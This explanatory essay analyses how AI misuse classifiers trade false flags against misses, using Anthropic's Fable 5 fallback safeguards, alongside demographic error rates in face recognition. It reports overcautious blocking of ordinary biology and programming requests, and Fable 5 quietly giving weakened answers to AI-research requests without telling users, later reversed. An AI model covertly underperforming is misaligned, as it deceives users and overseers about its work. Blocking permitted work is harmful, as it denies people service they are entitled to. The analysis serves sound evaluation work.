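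The evidence on the September change is better than the evidence on the August one because Anthropic tested both harmful and harmless requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in an internal test. Anthropic also sampled cyber-related traffic from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5. Raising the threshold alone would normally make the classifiers miss some harmful examples, so these results suggest that the classifiers improved or that the rules became narrower.

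By the rule of three, a classifier that catches all 300 harmful examples in a test could still have a miss rate of 1%. A perfect score also doesn't show whether the classifier would have caught every example at a higher threshold. Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber abilities, so it evidently does not treat the perfect score as proof that the margin is unnecessary.

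### Fallback instead of refusal

Fallback makes each false positive less harmful, because the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of none. In the launch announcement, Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". By August, flagged biology questions went to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which made each remaining false positive a little less harmful still.

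Suppose the weaker model's answer is worth 90% as much to an honest user as the stronger model's. A false positive then costs a tenth of what a refusal would, and the likelihood ratio needed to flag a request also falls to a tenth. If a miss costs 50 refusals, the cheapest option in the invented example was to refuse at the middle threshold, for a total of 2,640. With fallback, a miss costs as much as 500 false positives, and the low threshold becomes the cheapest:

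| Threshold | Total cost with refusal | Total cost with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,310 | 981 |
| Middle | 2,640 | 2,064 |
| High | 5,100 | 5,010 |

So a company that introduces fallback should flag more requests than before. False flags rise from 640 to 4,810 and misses fall from 40 to 10, but the total harm from both kinds of error drops by more than half. A high fallback rate is therefore not directly comparable with a high refusal rate, which is partly why Anthropic could accept a setting that affected up to one session in 20.

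The calculation assumes the weaker model is no use to the people the classifier catches. If it gave them half as much harmful help as the stronger model, each of the 190 misuse requests caught at the low threshold would still add 25 to the total, bringing it to 5,731. Refusing at the middle threshold would give a much lower total. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model.

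That matters less as long as anyone can use the fallback model directly. Attackers who reach Opus 4.8 through Fable gain nothing they could not have had by choosing Opus 4.8 themselves. Anthropic uses similar reasoning to conclude that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because its classifiers fired consistently on all the cyber tests. The argument covers only the risk Fable adds, so Opus 4.8 still needs adequate safeguards of its own.

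### Was the margin too wide?

Anthropic defends the wide margin on the grounds that misuse of biology "could potentially be catastrophic" and estimates that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The delay would also have affected people who had no interest in biology or security.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*. Mowshowitz calls the safeguards overeager, but notes that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms, so a user whose requests sometimes fall back is still better off than one who has only Opus. Mowshowitz still wants fallbacks cut to 1% of sessions and later to 0.1%. From a starting point of 5%, these would be cuts of 80% and 98%.

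The comparison with Opus is fair for June, when the choice was between a heavily guarded Fable and no Fable. It becomes less persuasive over time, because the company could later offer the same model with a narrower margin, and the loss to users has to be measured against that option. The effect of the safeguards can be roughly measured for Fable 5.1, because it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers to vetted users with looser safeguards. According to paddo, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Anthropic's footnote attributes the gap to cyber safeguards, though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

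Anthropic bears part of this cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the September changes as a response to customers' complaints about safeguards, among other things. A miss mostly harms people who are not customers. A company that counted only its own losses could therefore set its threshold too high, and pressure from customers makes this more likely.

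Whether the June margin was too wide depends on numbers that are not public. If one session in 100,000 involved serious misuse and the safeguards caught all of it, a fallback rate of 5% would affect about 5,000 harmless sessions for each one involving serious misuse. If each affected harmless session lost a dollar of value, each catch would cost $5,000. That is very little to pay to stop a biological weapon, but probably too much to stop a port scan. If misuse were a hundred times rarer, each catch would cost $500,000.

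Even these averages would not settle how wide the margin should be, because the requests at its outer edge are the least likely to be harmful, so blocking them stops the least misuse for each harmless request refused. To judge whether they should be blocked, outsiders would need the miss rates for both the wide margin and a narrower one. Anthropic could have published this comparison for biology with the August update. Without it, critics cannot show that the earlier setting blocked millions of harmless questions with no safety benefit, and Anthropic has not shown that the new setting lets through hardly any more misuse.

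## Why do false matches in biometric searches fall unevenly on demographic groups?

Face recognition software tends to give two strangers a higher similarity score if they are of the same sex, race and age, and these scores run higher in some groups than in others. A single threshold therefore produces different false match rates for different groups, which researchers call a demographic differential. In a gallery search, the difference also depends on who is in the gallery and whom the operator searches for.

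### A false match rate for each pair of groups

The binomial model uses one false match rate (FMR) for everyone. In its note on gallery searches, NIST replaces this with a matrix that has a separate rate for each pair of groups. Let FMR_ij be the rate between groups i and j, and n_j the number of people from group j in the gallery. When false matches are rare, a search for someone from group i who is not enrolled has

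FPIR_i ≈ FMR_i1 × n_1 + FMR_i2 × n_2 + …,

with one term for each group in the gallery. The group's expected number of false positives, which is FPIR_i times the number of such searches, therefore depends on how many of the group's members are in the gallery, how often they falsely match each other, how often they falsely match other groups, and how often the operator searches for them.

Suppose the FMR is one in 100 million within group A, one in 10 million within group B, and one in a billion between the two. The same algorithm then gives:

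| Gallery | FPIR for A | FPIR for B |
|---|---|---|
| 950,000 A and 50,000 B | 0.96% | 0.60% |
| 900,000 A and 100,000 B | 0.91% | 1.09% |
| 500,000 of each | 0.55% | 5.05% |

In the middle row, the figure for B is 100,000 × 10⁻⁷ + 900,000 × 10⁻⁹, or 0.0109. Two members of B are ten times as likely to falsely match each other as two members of A, but the gallery holds a ninth as many members of B, so the two groups' rates are nearly equal. An auditor who saw only those two rates would miss the tenfold difference in the algorithm.

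Even with this gallery, false matches can fall unevenly when police search for one group more often relative to its population. If police run 50,000 searches for each group in a population of 9 million A and 1 million B, about 455 searches for A and 545 for B return a false match. That is about 0.5 false matches per 10,000 residents for A and 5.5 for B.

The FPIR measures the risk to the person searched for, such as a spectator at a stadium gate. When police search with a photo of an unknown suspect, a false match harms the enrolled person the system wrongly returns. That person's risk depends on the number of searches and the false match rates, not on the size of the gallery. With the same 50,000 searches for each group, an enrolled member of B can expect 0.00505 false matches, about nine times the 0.00055 for an enrolled member of A.

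*Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) tested how the gallery's demographic makeup affects false matches, which it calls the watchlist imbalance effect. The test ran ArcFace, an open-source face recognition system, on photos of about 13,000 people. The false match rate (FMR) was almost four times as high among women as among men, and a man and a woman were falsely matched about a tenth as often as two people of the same sex. With a balanced gallery, women had the higher false positive identification rate (FPIR). When 75% of the gallery was male, the rates were nearly identical, and at 90% men had the higher rate. NIST's formula gives a similar result. If the FMR between the sexes is a tenth of the men's rate, the two FPIRs are equal when about 81% of the gallery is male.

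The researchers' version of the formula somewhat overestimated each FPIR but predicted the ratio between women's and men's rates very closely. An operator who knows the matrix and the gallery can therefore estimate how unequal a search system will be before using it, provided the system compares every pair of photos.

### Why strangers in the same group get high scores

Some facial features that help identify a person, such as nose width, also vary with sex and ancestry. In *The Effect of Broad and Specific Demographic Homogeneity on the Imposter Distributions*, Howard, Sirotin and Vemury (2019) found that one commercial algorithm's false match rate at a fixed threshold was more than 400 times as high between people of the same age, gender and race as between people who differed. This pattern of higher false match rates within demographic groups than between them is called broad homogeneity.

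Specific homogeneity refers to differences among the within-group rates. In the same study, the rate was highest among older white men and lowest among older Black men. In most other tests, the rate was higher among Black people than among white people, so one algorithm's pattern may not hold for another.

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, compared five commercial face algorithms with an iris algorithm on 333 volunteers. All five face algorithms showed broad homogeneity, but the iris algorithm did not. The researchers then split each algorithm's scores into independent patterns of variation and checked which patterns grouped people by race and gender. This grouping accounted for an average of 10% of the variation in face scores and less than 2% in iris scores.

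Rebuilding the face scores without the patterns that grouped people reduced the homogeneity, but it also brought the scores for strangers closer to the scores for two photos of the same person. Features linked to race and gender evidently carry some information about identity, so discarding them loses some accuracy.

The effect also makes false matches harder for people to catch. In a presentation, Howard and Sirotin (2022) reported that 80% of face recognition's false positives were between people of the same race and gender, whereas iris recognition's errors were random with respect to race and gender. A reviewer can easily reject a match between a young woman and an old man, but not one between two similar-looking women of the same age.

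### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

A small shift in scores can greatly change the false match rate, because false matches come from the extreme upper tail of the scores for strangers. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group X and 0.5 in group Y. Scores for two photos of the same person have the same spread and are centred on 8 in X and 8.5 in Y, so the algorithm can tell people apart equally well in both groups. But at a threshold of 5, the false match rate is about one in 3.5 million in X and one in 290,000 in Y, which makes Y's rate about 12 times as high. The miss rate is 0.13% in X and 0.02% in Y.

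*Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) found something close to this pattern in US mugshots. For one algorithm, the average scores for photos of the same person and photos of different people were about as far apart for African Americans as for white people (6.69 and 6.59 on a standard measure of separation). But at the same threshold, African Americans had more false positives and fewer misses than white people.

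In other cases the algorithm is worse at distinguishing members of one group. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that among white, African American and Asian people alike, ArcFace gave women higher similarity scores than men when two photos showed different people and lower scores when they showed the same person. Raising the threshold for women would bring their false match rate down to the men's, but would widen the gap in missed matches.

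### NIST's tests of 189 algorithms

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) is the largest study of these differences. NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US arrests, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In application photos, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women generally had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

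Those figures come from one-to-one comparisons. For gallery searches, the researchers ran three experiments on mugshots, comparing Black men with white men, Black women with Black men, and white women with white men. With many algorithms, Black women had an FPIR about ten times that of Black men at the same threshold. Grother and colleagues suggest that high-scoring strangers may also cause misses by ranking above the right woman.

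Search algorithms from several developers, including Idemia and NEC, had no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups. NIST noted in its announcement of the study that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

*The Critics Were Wrong*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, uses the study to argue against critics of face recognition. It points out that at one threshold, seven of the top one-to-one algorithms had no false positive bias between white men, Black men, Asian men and white women. Several had rates of 0.003% or less for Black or Asian women, compared with 0.001% for white men. These rates are tiny for unlocking a phone, but in a gallery of a million people, a false match rate of 0.003% means 30 false matches per search. A search system therefore has to use a much higher threshold, where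 the ratio between groups may be different.

### The UK police test

The National Physical Laboratory test of the Police National Database's search software, which the Home Office published in December 2025, removed the effect of the gallery. The laboratory enrolled about 30,000 images from each of six groups and searched for 401 volunteers. Differences in the FPIR therefore come from the algorithm's false match rates and not from one group's larger presence:

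| Group | FPIR at 0.70 | FPIR at 0.75 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group but increases the ratio between the groups' false match rates, as it would with the bell curves. The rate for Black women is 8.5 times that for white men at a threshold of 0.70 and 24 times at 0.75.

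At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women. But the white women's rate probably reflects a single false positive, since its standard error is as large as the rate. If the laboratory ran about 800 searches for white women, in line with their share of the volunteers, one false positive would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. Even at that rate, the ratio would be about 17.

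A balanced gallery isolates the algorithm's part in the problem, but it doesn't show what happens in police work. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would be wrongly returned if the people searched for had the same mix of groups as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, the top-ranked false candidates would be:

| Group | Share of searches | Share of false candidates |
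|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

If each group were searched for equally often, 37% of false candidates would be Black women and 4% would be white men. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. Even so, Black women's share of false candidates is about nine times their share of searches, while white men's share of false candidates is less than half their share of searches.

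The real gallery is not balanced either. If its mix also resembled arrests, white men would make up 69% of it instead of 17%, and Black women 1%. White men's FPIR at 0.75 would then rise from 1.6% to about 6%, and Black women's would fall from 38.5% to about 3%. These estimates come from the binomial model, assuming a gallery of the same size and counting only matches within a group. At 0.80 there were too few false matches among white men to make the same calculation. The estimates are rough, because real comparisons are not independent and some false matches cross groups, but they show that a police force cannot take its own error rates from the laboratory's table.

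Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* raises another objection, that the laboratory tested version 5.5 of the software when the current version was 5.9. The vendor says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. But the laboratory tested version 5.5 because the police used it, and upgrades the police had not installed could not reduce the bias in their searches. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the police system ran about 25,000 searches a month against 19 million images.

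### Raising the threshold for everyone

The simplest remedy is to raise the single threshold until even the worst-affected group has an acceptable false positive rate. This increases misses for every group, including those that had few false matches to begin with. In the UK test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cuts the FPIR for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. White men already had no false positives at 0.80, but their miss rate rises from 1.2% to 3.0%. For Black men, the miss rate rises from 1.1% to 4.7%.

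A high enough threshold eliminates the inequality in false positives but creates one in misses. At 0.90 the test had no false positives, but the software missed 13% of enrolled Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. Whether a miss is bad for the person depends on the purpose of the search. A miss helps a suspect avoid arrest, but it may leave a missing person unidentified.

British police chiefs tried this remedy by raising the match threshold. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on documents that it and the Guardian saw, reports that forces complained about getting fewer potential suspects. Briefly, which republished the story, adds that the higher threshold cut the share of searches with potential matches from 56% to 14%, and that police chiefs reversed the change the following month. At 25,000 searches a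 month, that is a drop from about 14,000 searches with potential matches to 3,500.

It is unknown how many of the lost leads were correct. On the laboratory's good photos, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 loses only 2.4% of correct matches, which would suggest that most of the lost leads were wrong, but police often search with poor images from security cameras, where correct matches also score low. To find out, the police would have had to follow up a sample of the leads that the higher threshold removed.

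In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said that the data protection regulator had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### Changing the algorithm

Grother and colleagues at NIST found raised false positive rates on East Asian faces, but many algorithms developed in China did not have them. More varied training photos might therefore reduce the differences. However, NIST tested finished algorithms and did not train any, so it could not separate the effect of the photos from the developers' other choices.

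*Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* (2021), which collects expert opinions, reports that reducing the differences between groups frequently lowers overall performance. NIST found that the most equitable search algorithms are among the most accurate. Both can be true because forcing an existing algorithm to ignore useful features can make it worse, while a developer with better methods can reduce both false matches and missed matches for every group.

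Search algorithms that stabilise the highest scores between strangers have had the best results so far. This adjustment works much like setting a separate threshold for each search, without needing to know the person's race or sex. A one-to-one system cannot do this in the same way because it has no gallery to compare with.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia, one of the developers whose search algorithms had no detectable differences in NIST's study. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors on the same test data over a wide range of thresholds. An error-free test of 401 people cannot rule out differences in a gallery a hundred times as large. The results are more informative at a deliberately loose threshold, where the overall FPIR was 5%. Differences by ethnicity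 and gender were not statistically significant at that threshold, but people aged 21 to 29 still had almost three times the FPIR of those over 41.

At a very strict threshold, where the software missed 5% of enrolled people overall, it missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. The tail adjustment, if this version uses it, does not equalise misses across these groups. The evidence also rests on few people, because the laboratory used the 2022 dataset again to test Corsight's live face recognition software (National Physical Laboratory, 2026).

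Methods that avoid score thresholds may help too. Bhatta and colleagues use the ranks of a candidate's other photos to decide whether the person is enrolled. They found only slight differences in accuracy between groups, with slightly lower accuracy for women in some conditions. NIST suggests requiring an iris match as well as a face match, but that is impractical for surveillance because the cameras rarely capture a usable iris.

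### A separate threshold for each group

Krishnapriya and colleagues' results suggest the alternative of setting a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same false match rate. If the groups' scores differ only by a shift, as in the bell-curve example, this also equalises their miss rates.

Using different thresholds to equalize false positive rates between groups does not equalize their miss rates if the algorithm distinguishes matches from non-matches less well in one group. In the UK test, Black women at a threshold of 0.85 and white men at 0.75 had similar false positive identification rates (FPIRs), 1.2% and 1.6%. But the software missed 2.0% of the Black women and 0.7% of the white men. Those miss rates probably represent only about ten and five searches, so part of the gap may be chance.

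Grother and colleagues reject this proposal for one-to-one checks, partly on security grounds. If a passport recorded the holder's group and the gate set its threshold accordingly, impostors would seek stolen passports from the groups with the lowest thresholds. The operator would also have to work out the right thresholds and keep them up to date.

A police search is harder still, because nobody knows who is in the photo. The software would have to guess the person's race, sex and age from the face, and some of those guesses would be wrong. Dividing six groups into four age bands each makes 24 groups and 300 pairs, counting each group paired with itself, and each pair has its own false match rate. Showing that the FPIR is below 0.1% in all 24 groups would take about 72,000 searches with no false matches. A change in the gallery could then make the thresholds wrong again.

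The law is also an obstacle to setting different thresholds by race. Britain's Equality Act 2010 generally forbids treating someone less favourably because of race, and a public body cannot normally defend such treatment as proportionate. A white man wrongly returned as a suspect could argue that the higher threshold used for Black men would have spared him. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 does not cover police searches, but it prohibits much the same technique in employment tests, where employers may not use different cutoff scores by race or sex.

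A single threshold also carries legal risk. British public authorities must have due regard to equality in their work, and they must justify a neutral rule that puts one racial group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is harder to justify once a police force knows the size of the disparity and can buy software with a smaller one.

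## Which users of AI systems are wrongly flagged most often?

A misuse classifier makes most of its false flags on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, and an average over all traffic hides this. Suppose biology students send 1% of a service's harmless requests, and the classifier flags 5% of those but only 0.01% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.06%.

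The students account for 0.05 of those 0.06 percentage points, so they receive about 83% of the false flags. A student who sends 20 requests a day can expect a false flag every day, while anyone else who sends 20 can expect one every 500 days.

The average error rate sets only a loose limit on the rate for a small group. If the overall rate is 0.06%, a group that sends 1% of harmless requests can have a rate of up to 6%, and one that sends 0.1% can have a rate of up to 60%. A company could block every request from a group that sends 0.06% of harmless requests and still report the same average.

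The overall rate can also fall without any improvement in the classifier. If the students leave, it drops from 0.06% to 0.01% because it no longer includes the people with the most false flags.

### Flags by subject

An anonymous tester measured Fable 5's error rates by subject in June 2026. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes how the tester took 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, using the first 15 in each of eight subjects. Fable 5 received each question separately, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. It blocked 43 of the 120:

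| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| School mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to recover their energy stores after hard exercise. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards rather than the test software.

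The overall figure of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. Half the questions were in biology, chemistry and medicine, and Fable 5 blocked 72% of those and none of the rest. A test with a larger share of philosophy questions would have produced a lower overall figure.

The samples are also small. All 15 school biology questions were blocked, so the true rate for similar questions is probably above 80%. None of the 45 requests in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were blocked, but the true rate for such requests could still be as high as about 6%. Someone who sends 20 of them a day could get anywhere from no false flags to more than one a day.

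Fable 5's classifier blocked 26 of the 30 school biology and virology questions, including elementary ones. This was largely deliberate, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. The tester emphasises that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, the more dangerous subject, but the evidence for that difference is weaker. All four questions that got through were about virology, and if the two subjects had the same true block rate, all four would fall in a single subject about 10% of the time.

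The test used exam questions, which are not a sample of real traffic, and its results reflect a single point in time. A journalist at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" the day after launch and triggered a fallback, but the same question got a normal answer by the time the article was finished. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August, so the same test would probably find far fewer blocks now.

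### Benchmark scores

Professional testers ran into the same safeguards, and their results show that a large effect on one subject can leave an average almost unchanged. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI, one in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had flagged and one in which each flagged question counted as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall Vals Index fell only slightly between the two, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took the model from second place to 94th.

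On GPQA, Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% of the questions correctly, and Opus 4.8 correctly answered another 37.62%, so the classifiers must have flagged between 38% and 44% of the questions. The rate in biology and chemistry was probably higher, because GPQA also includes physics, which the classifiers are not meant to cover.

Other testers found lower rates on broader sets of tasks. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks for AI agents, and 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. These numbers don't measure how often a typical user is flagged, because benchmark designers choose hard technical problems that typical users rarely ask about. A scientist or engineer who asks about such problems every day may be flagged at a rate closer to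 the benchmarks' than to Anthropic's average of less than 5% of sessions.

In cybersecurity, the type of task seems to matter more than the topic. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all cybersecurity questions, but in the anonymous test it answered all 15 questions on computer security. The anonymous tester suggests that the classifier may react to code and practical operations rather than concepts. If so, professionals who test systems would be flagged far more often than students revising for a security exam.

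### Programmers, scientists and AI researchers

Complaints give a rough idea of who else gets flagged. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a news report, lists problems that programmers reported to Anthropic. One user could not get help editing a résumé for a job as an application security architect. Another asked Anthropic to allow work on laboratory management systems that had nothing to do with research. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger a flag.

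In each of these cases, the user's work required words associated with a prohibited topic but didn't involve the prohibited activity. A security architect's résumé has to mention attacks, and software for a biology laboratory has to mention samples and reagents. People in these fields can be flagged even when they are doing office work.

AI researchers complained instead that Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weakened answers, without telling the user, to requests that its safeguards classed as frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised within a day or so of the launch and made these interventions visible.

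*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the boundary between frontier development and the rest of AI research, including much safety research, is blurry at best. A safety researcher who trains a model to study how it learns to deceive uses much the same code as someone who trains a commercial model. The essay predicts that safety work would be flagged too, based on Anthropic's history of overcautious filters. This is plausible, but the prediction isn't based on measurements of the classifier.

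While the interventions were hidden, nobody outside the company could have measured them. A user who received a weakened answer could not tell whether the classifier had flagged the request or the model had simply done badly, so any count based on complaints would have missed these false positives.

Some people work in two restricted fields at once. Someone who trains models on protein data, for example, can trigger the safeguards on both biology and AI development. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the rules would obstruct the use of AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

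Complaints are a poor guide to which group is wrongly flagged at the highest rate. Programmers already use GitHub, where Anthropic collects bug reports for its coding tool, and well-known scientists have large audiences on social media. A nurse or a schoolchild with the same problem is more likely to switch to something else without complaining.

### The same flag in different products

Users who are wrongly flagged equally often can be affected very differently, depending on how they reach the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request normally goes to Opus 4.8, which answers it. Through the API, which other companies' software uses, the same flag produced a refusal unless the developer had switched on this fallback.

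The anonymous tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which normally falls back as well. In this test it instead returned an error saying that the request appeared to violate the usage policy, possibly because the tester ran each question as a separate automated command. According to the test report, such an error can stop a larger multi-agent job. A flagged chat user may hardly notice, but a company's overnight analysis of medical papers could stop after the first few papers without anyone finding out until morning.

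Anthropic's published improvements also differ by product and type of user. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September reduction of about 60% in cyber interventions per session is an average for Claude Code users. They write software, so they trigger the cyber classifier far more than people who use the chat app for homework or recipes, and the figure may not apply to anyone else. The announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, although some of the earlier interventions were correct flags under the old rules.

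The drop of about 85% in biology fallbacks reported in August is an average across products. In September Anthropic described it more narrowly, as a reduction in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests related to life sciences research and development still go to an Opus model. The update therefore mainly helped students, patients and doctors. Anthropic said at the time that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", so a working biologist may have noticed little change.

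That biologist can avoid the fallbacks by choosing a weaker model from the start. Anthropic says Opus 5 has no fallbacks for biology, chemistry or life-science questions because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Biologists who switch lose Fable 5's extra capability, but the flag statistics don't include this loss, because people who have stopped asking Fable 5 about biology no longer trigger its classifier.

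### Language and dialect

People can also be flagged because of how they write. Researchers studied this in offensive-language detectors before today's misuse classifiers existed. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on common datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The people who labelled the training data had rated the dialect as more toxic, and the models learned the association.

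Anthropic's weapons classifiers learn mostly from artificial examples based on written rules, so they may not inherit this bias. They could acquire a different one from the languages and styles of those examples. If nearly all the harmless examples are in standard English, for instance, the classifiers might treat unusual wording as a sign of danger.

The most recent test of a commercial safety service by language is Tuzhykov's study of Tuteliq Detect from October 2026. Besides English, it covered Ukrainian, several mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages, and Ukrainian in the Latin alphabet. One of the mixtures was Surzhyk, a blend of Ukrainian and Russian that many people in Ukraine speak. The results were:

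| Language | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | 95% interval for harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% | 1.3% | 0.7–2.4% |
| Ukrainian, written in Ukrainian | 92.6% | 4.3% | 2.1–8.7% |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 94.1% | 0.8% | 0.1–4.6% |
| Surzhyk | 97.9% | 0% | 0–7.6% |
| Ukrainian mixed with Russian | 95.2% | 0% | 0–8.4% |
| Ukrainian mixed with English | 100% | 2.3% | 0.4–12.1% |
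| Ukrainian in Latin letters | 97.6% | 0% | 0–8.6% |

If the results are taken at face value, the service wrongly flagged original Ukrainian text more than three times as often as English. It also caught more of the harmful cases in Ukrainian than in English, and its risk score separated harmful from harmless text equally well in both languages. That would fit the pattern in face recognition, where one group's scores all run somewhat higher than another's.

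But the test messages may explain the errors. In original Ukrainian text, the service wrongly flagged 7 of 36 minimally edited versions of harmful messages and none of the roughly 127 other harmless messages. In English, it flagged 3 of 111 such edited messages. Tuzhykov could not determine whether the service classifies edited Ukrainian messages less accurately or whether those messages still contained some of the harm, which would make the flags partly right.

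The translated messages provide a fairer comparison because they hold the content constant. Among 238 pairs of the same message in English and Ukrainian, the service classified only the English version correctly in 4 pairs and only the Ukrainian version correctly in 7. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. But people in Ukraine don't write like translated English, so this comparison may miss errors caused by slang or local references.

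The result for Surzhyk is encouraging but weak. The service flagged none of the harmless cases, but there were fewer than 50, so the true rate of wrong flags could be over 7%. A language model wrote all the messages, and nobody has shown that its Surzhyk resembles what people type. The vendor engaged the company that commissioned and paid for the study. According to Tuzhykov, the vendor saw the manuscript only to correct factual errors and had no editorial control.

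Tuteliq Detect screens for fraud and bullying, so none of this shows how a weapons or cyber classifier treats Ukrainian. But a tester could reuse the design by translating the same harmless biology questions into 20 languages and counting the flags in each.

### Stated identity and the people whom filters are meant to protect

What users say about themselves can affect whether an AI model refuses their requests. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, short biographies of invented users before their requests. The model refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the biography described the user as younger, female or Asian American. The user's favourite sports team also changed how often it refused. These refusals came from the model itself, not a separate classifier, and GPT-3.5 is now very old. But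 the exchange classifier that Anthropic described in January 2026 also scores requests in context, so what users say about themselves could affect its scores.

A classifier can be correct to treat users differently based on who they say they are. "I am a nurse" is weak evidence that a question about drug doses is legitimate, and a classifier would be right to use it if people didn't lie. But an attacker can type the same sentence, so a classifier that relies on it is easier to fool, while one that ignores it treats nurses like everyone else who asks about lethal doses.

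Filters can also flag members of the groups they are supposed to protect. Tuzhykov cites *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues that examined five commercial services that screen text for hate speech. The services missed indirect hate speech but wrongly flagged counter-speech (replies that argue against hatred) and slurs that a minority has reclaimed. In both cases, the writer repeats the words of a harmful message in order to respond to it.

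Tuzhykov ran a comparable test on fraud and bullying, in which Tuteliq Detect flagged none of 126 messages from victims describing a past incident and none of 133 educational or protective messages. By the rule of three, the true rates of wrongful flagging could still be as high as about 2.4% and 2.3%. The risk is greater in cybersecurity, because defenders often have to do more than talk about attacks. For example, they may need to reproduce one to check that a fix works.

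### A comparison with face recognition

A user's risk of being wrongly flagged by a misuse classifier depends mainly on the request. A biologist may be flagged all day at work and never in the evening while planning a holiday. In face recognition, by contrast, error rates vary with people's physical features, so a woman whose face resembles many others in the gallery has a higher risk of a false match at every camera that uses the same software.

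This gives users some control, since they can rephrase a question or choose another model. But that control is limited when the subject itself triggers the flag. A virologist cannot avoid writing about viruses, and disguising the topic is a method attackers use.

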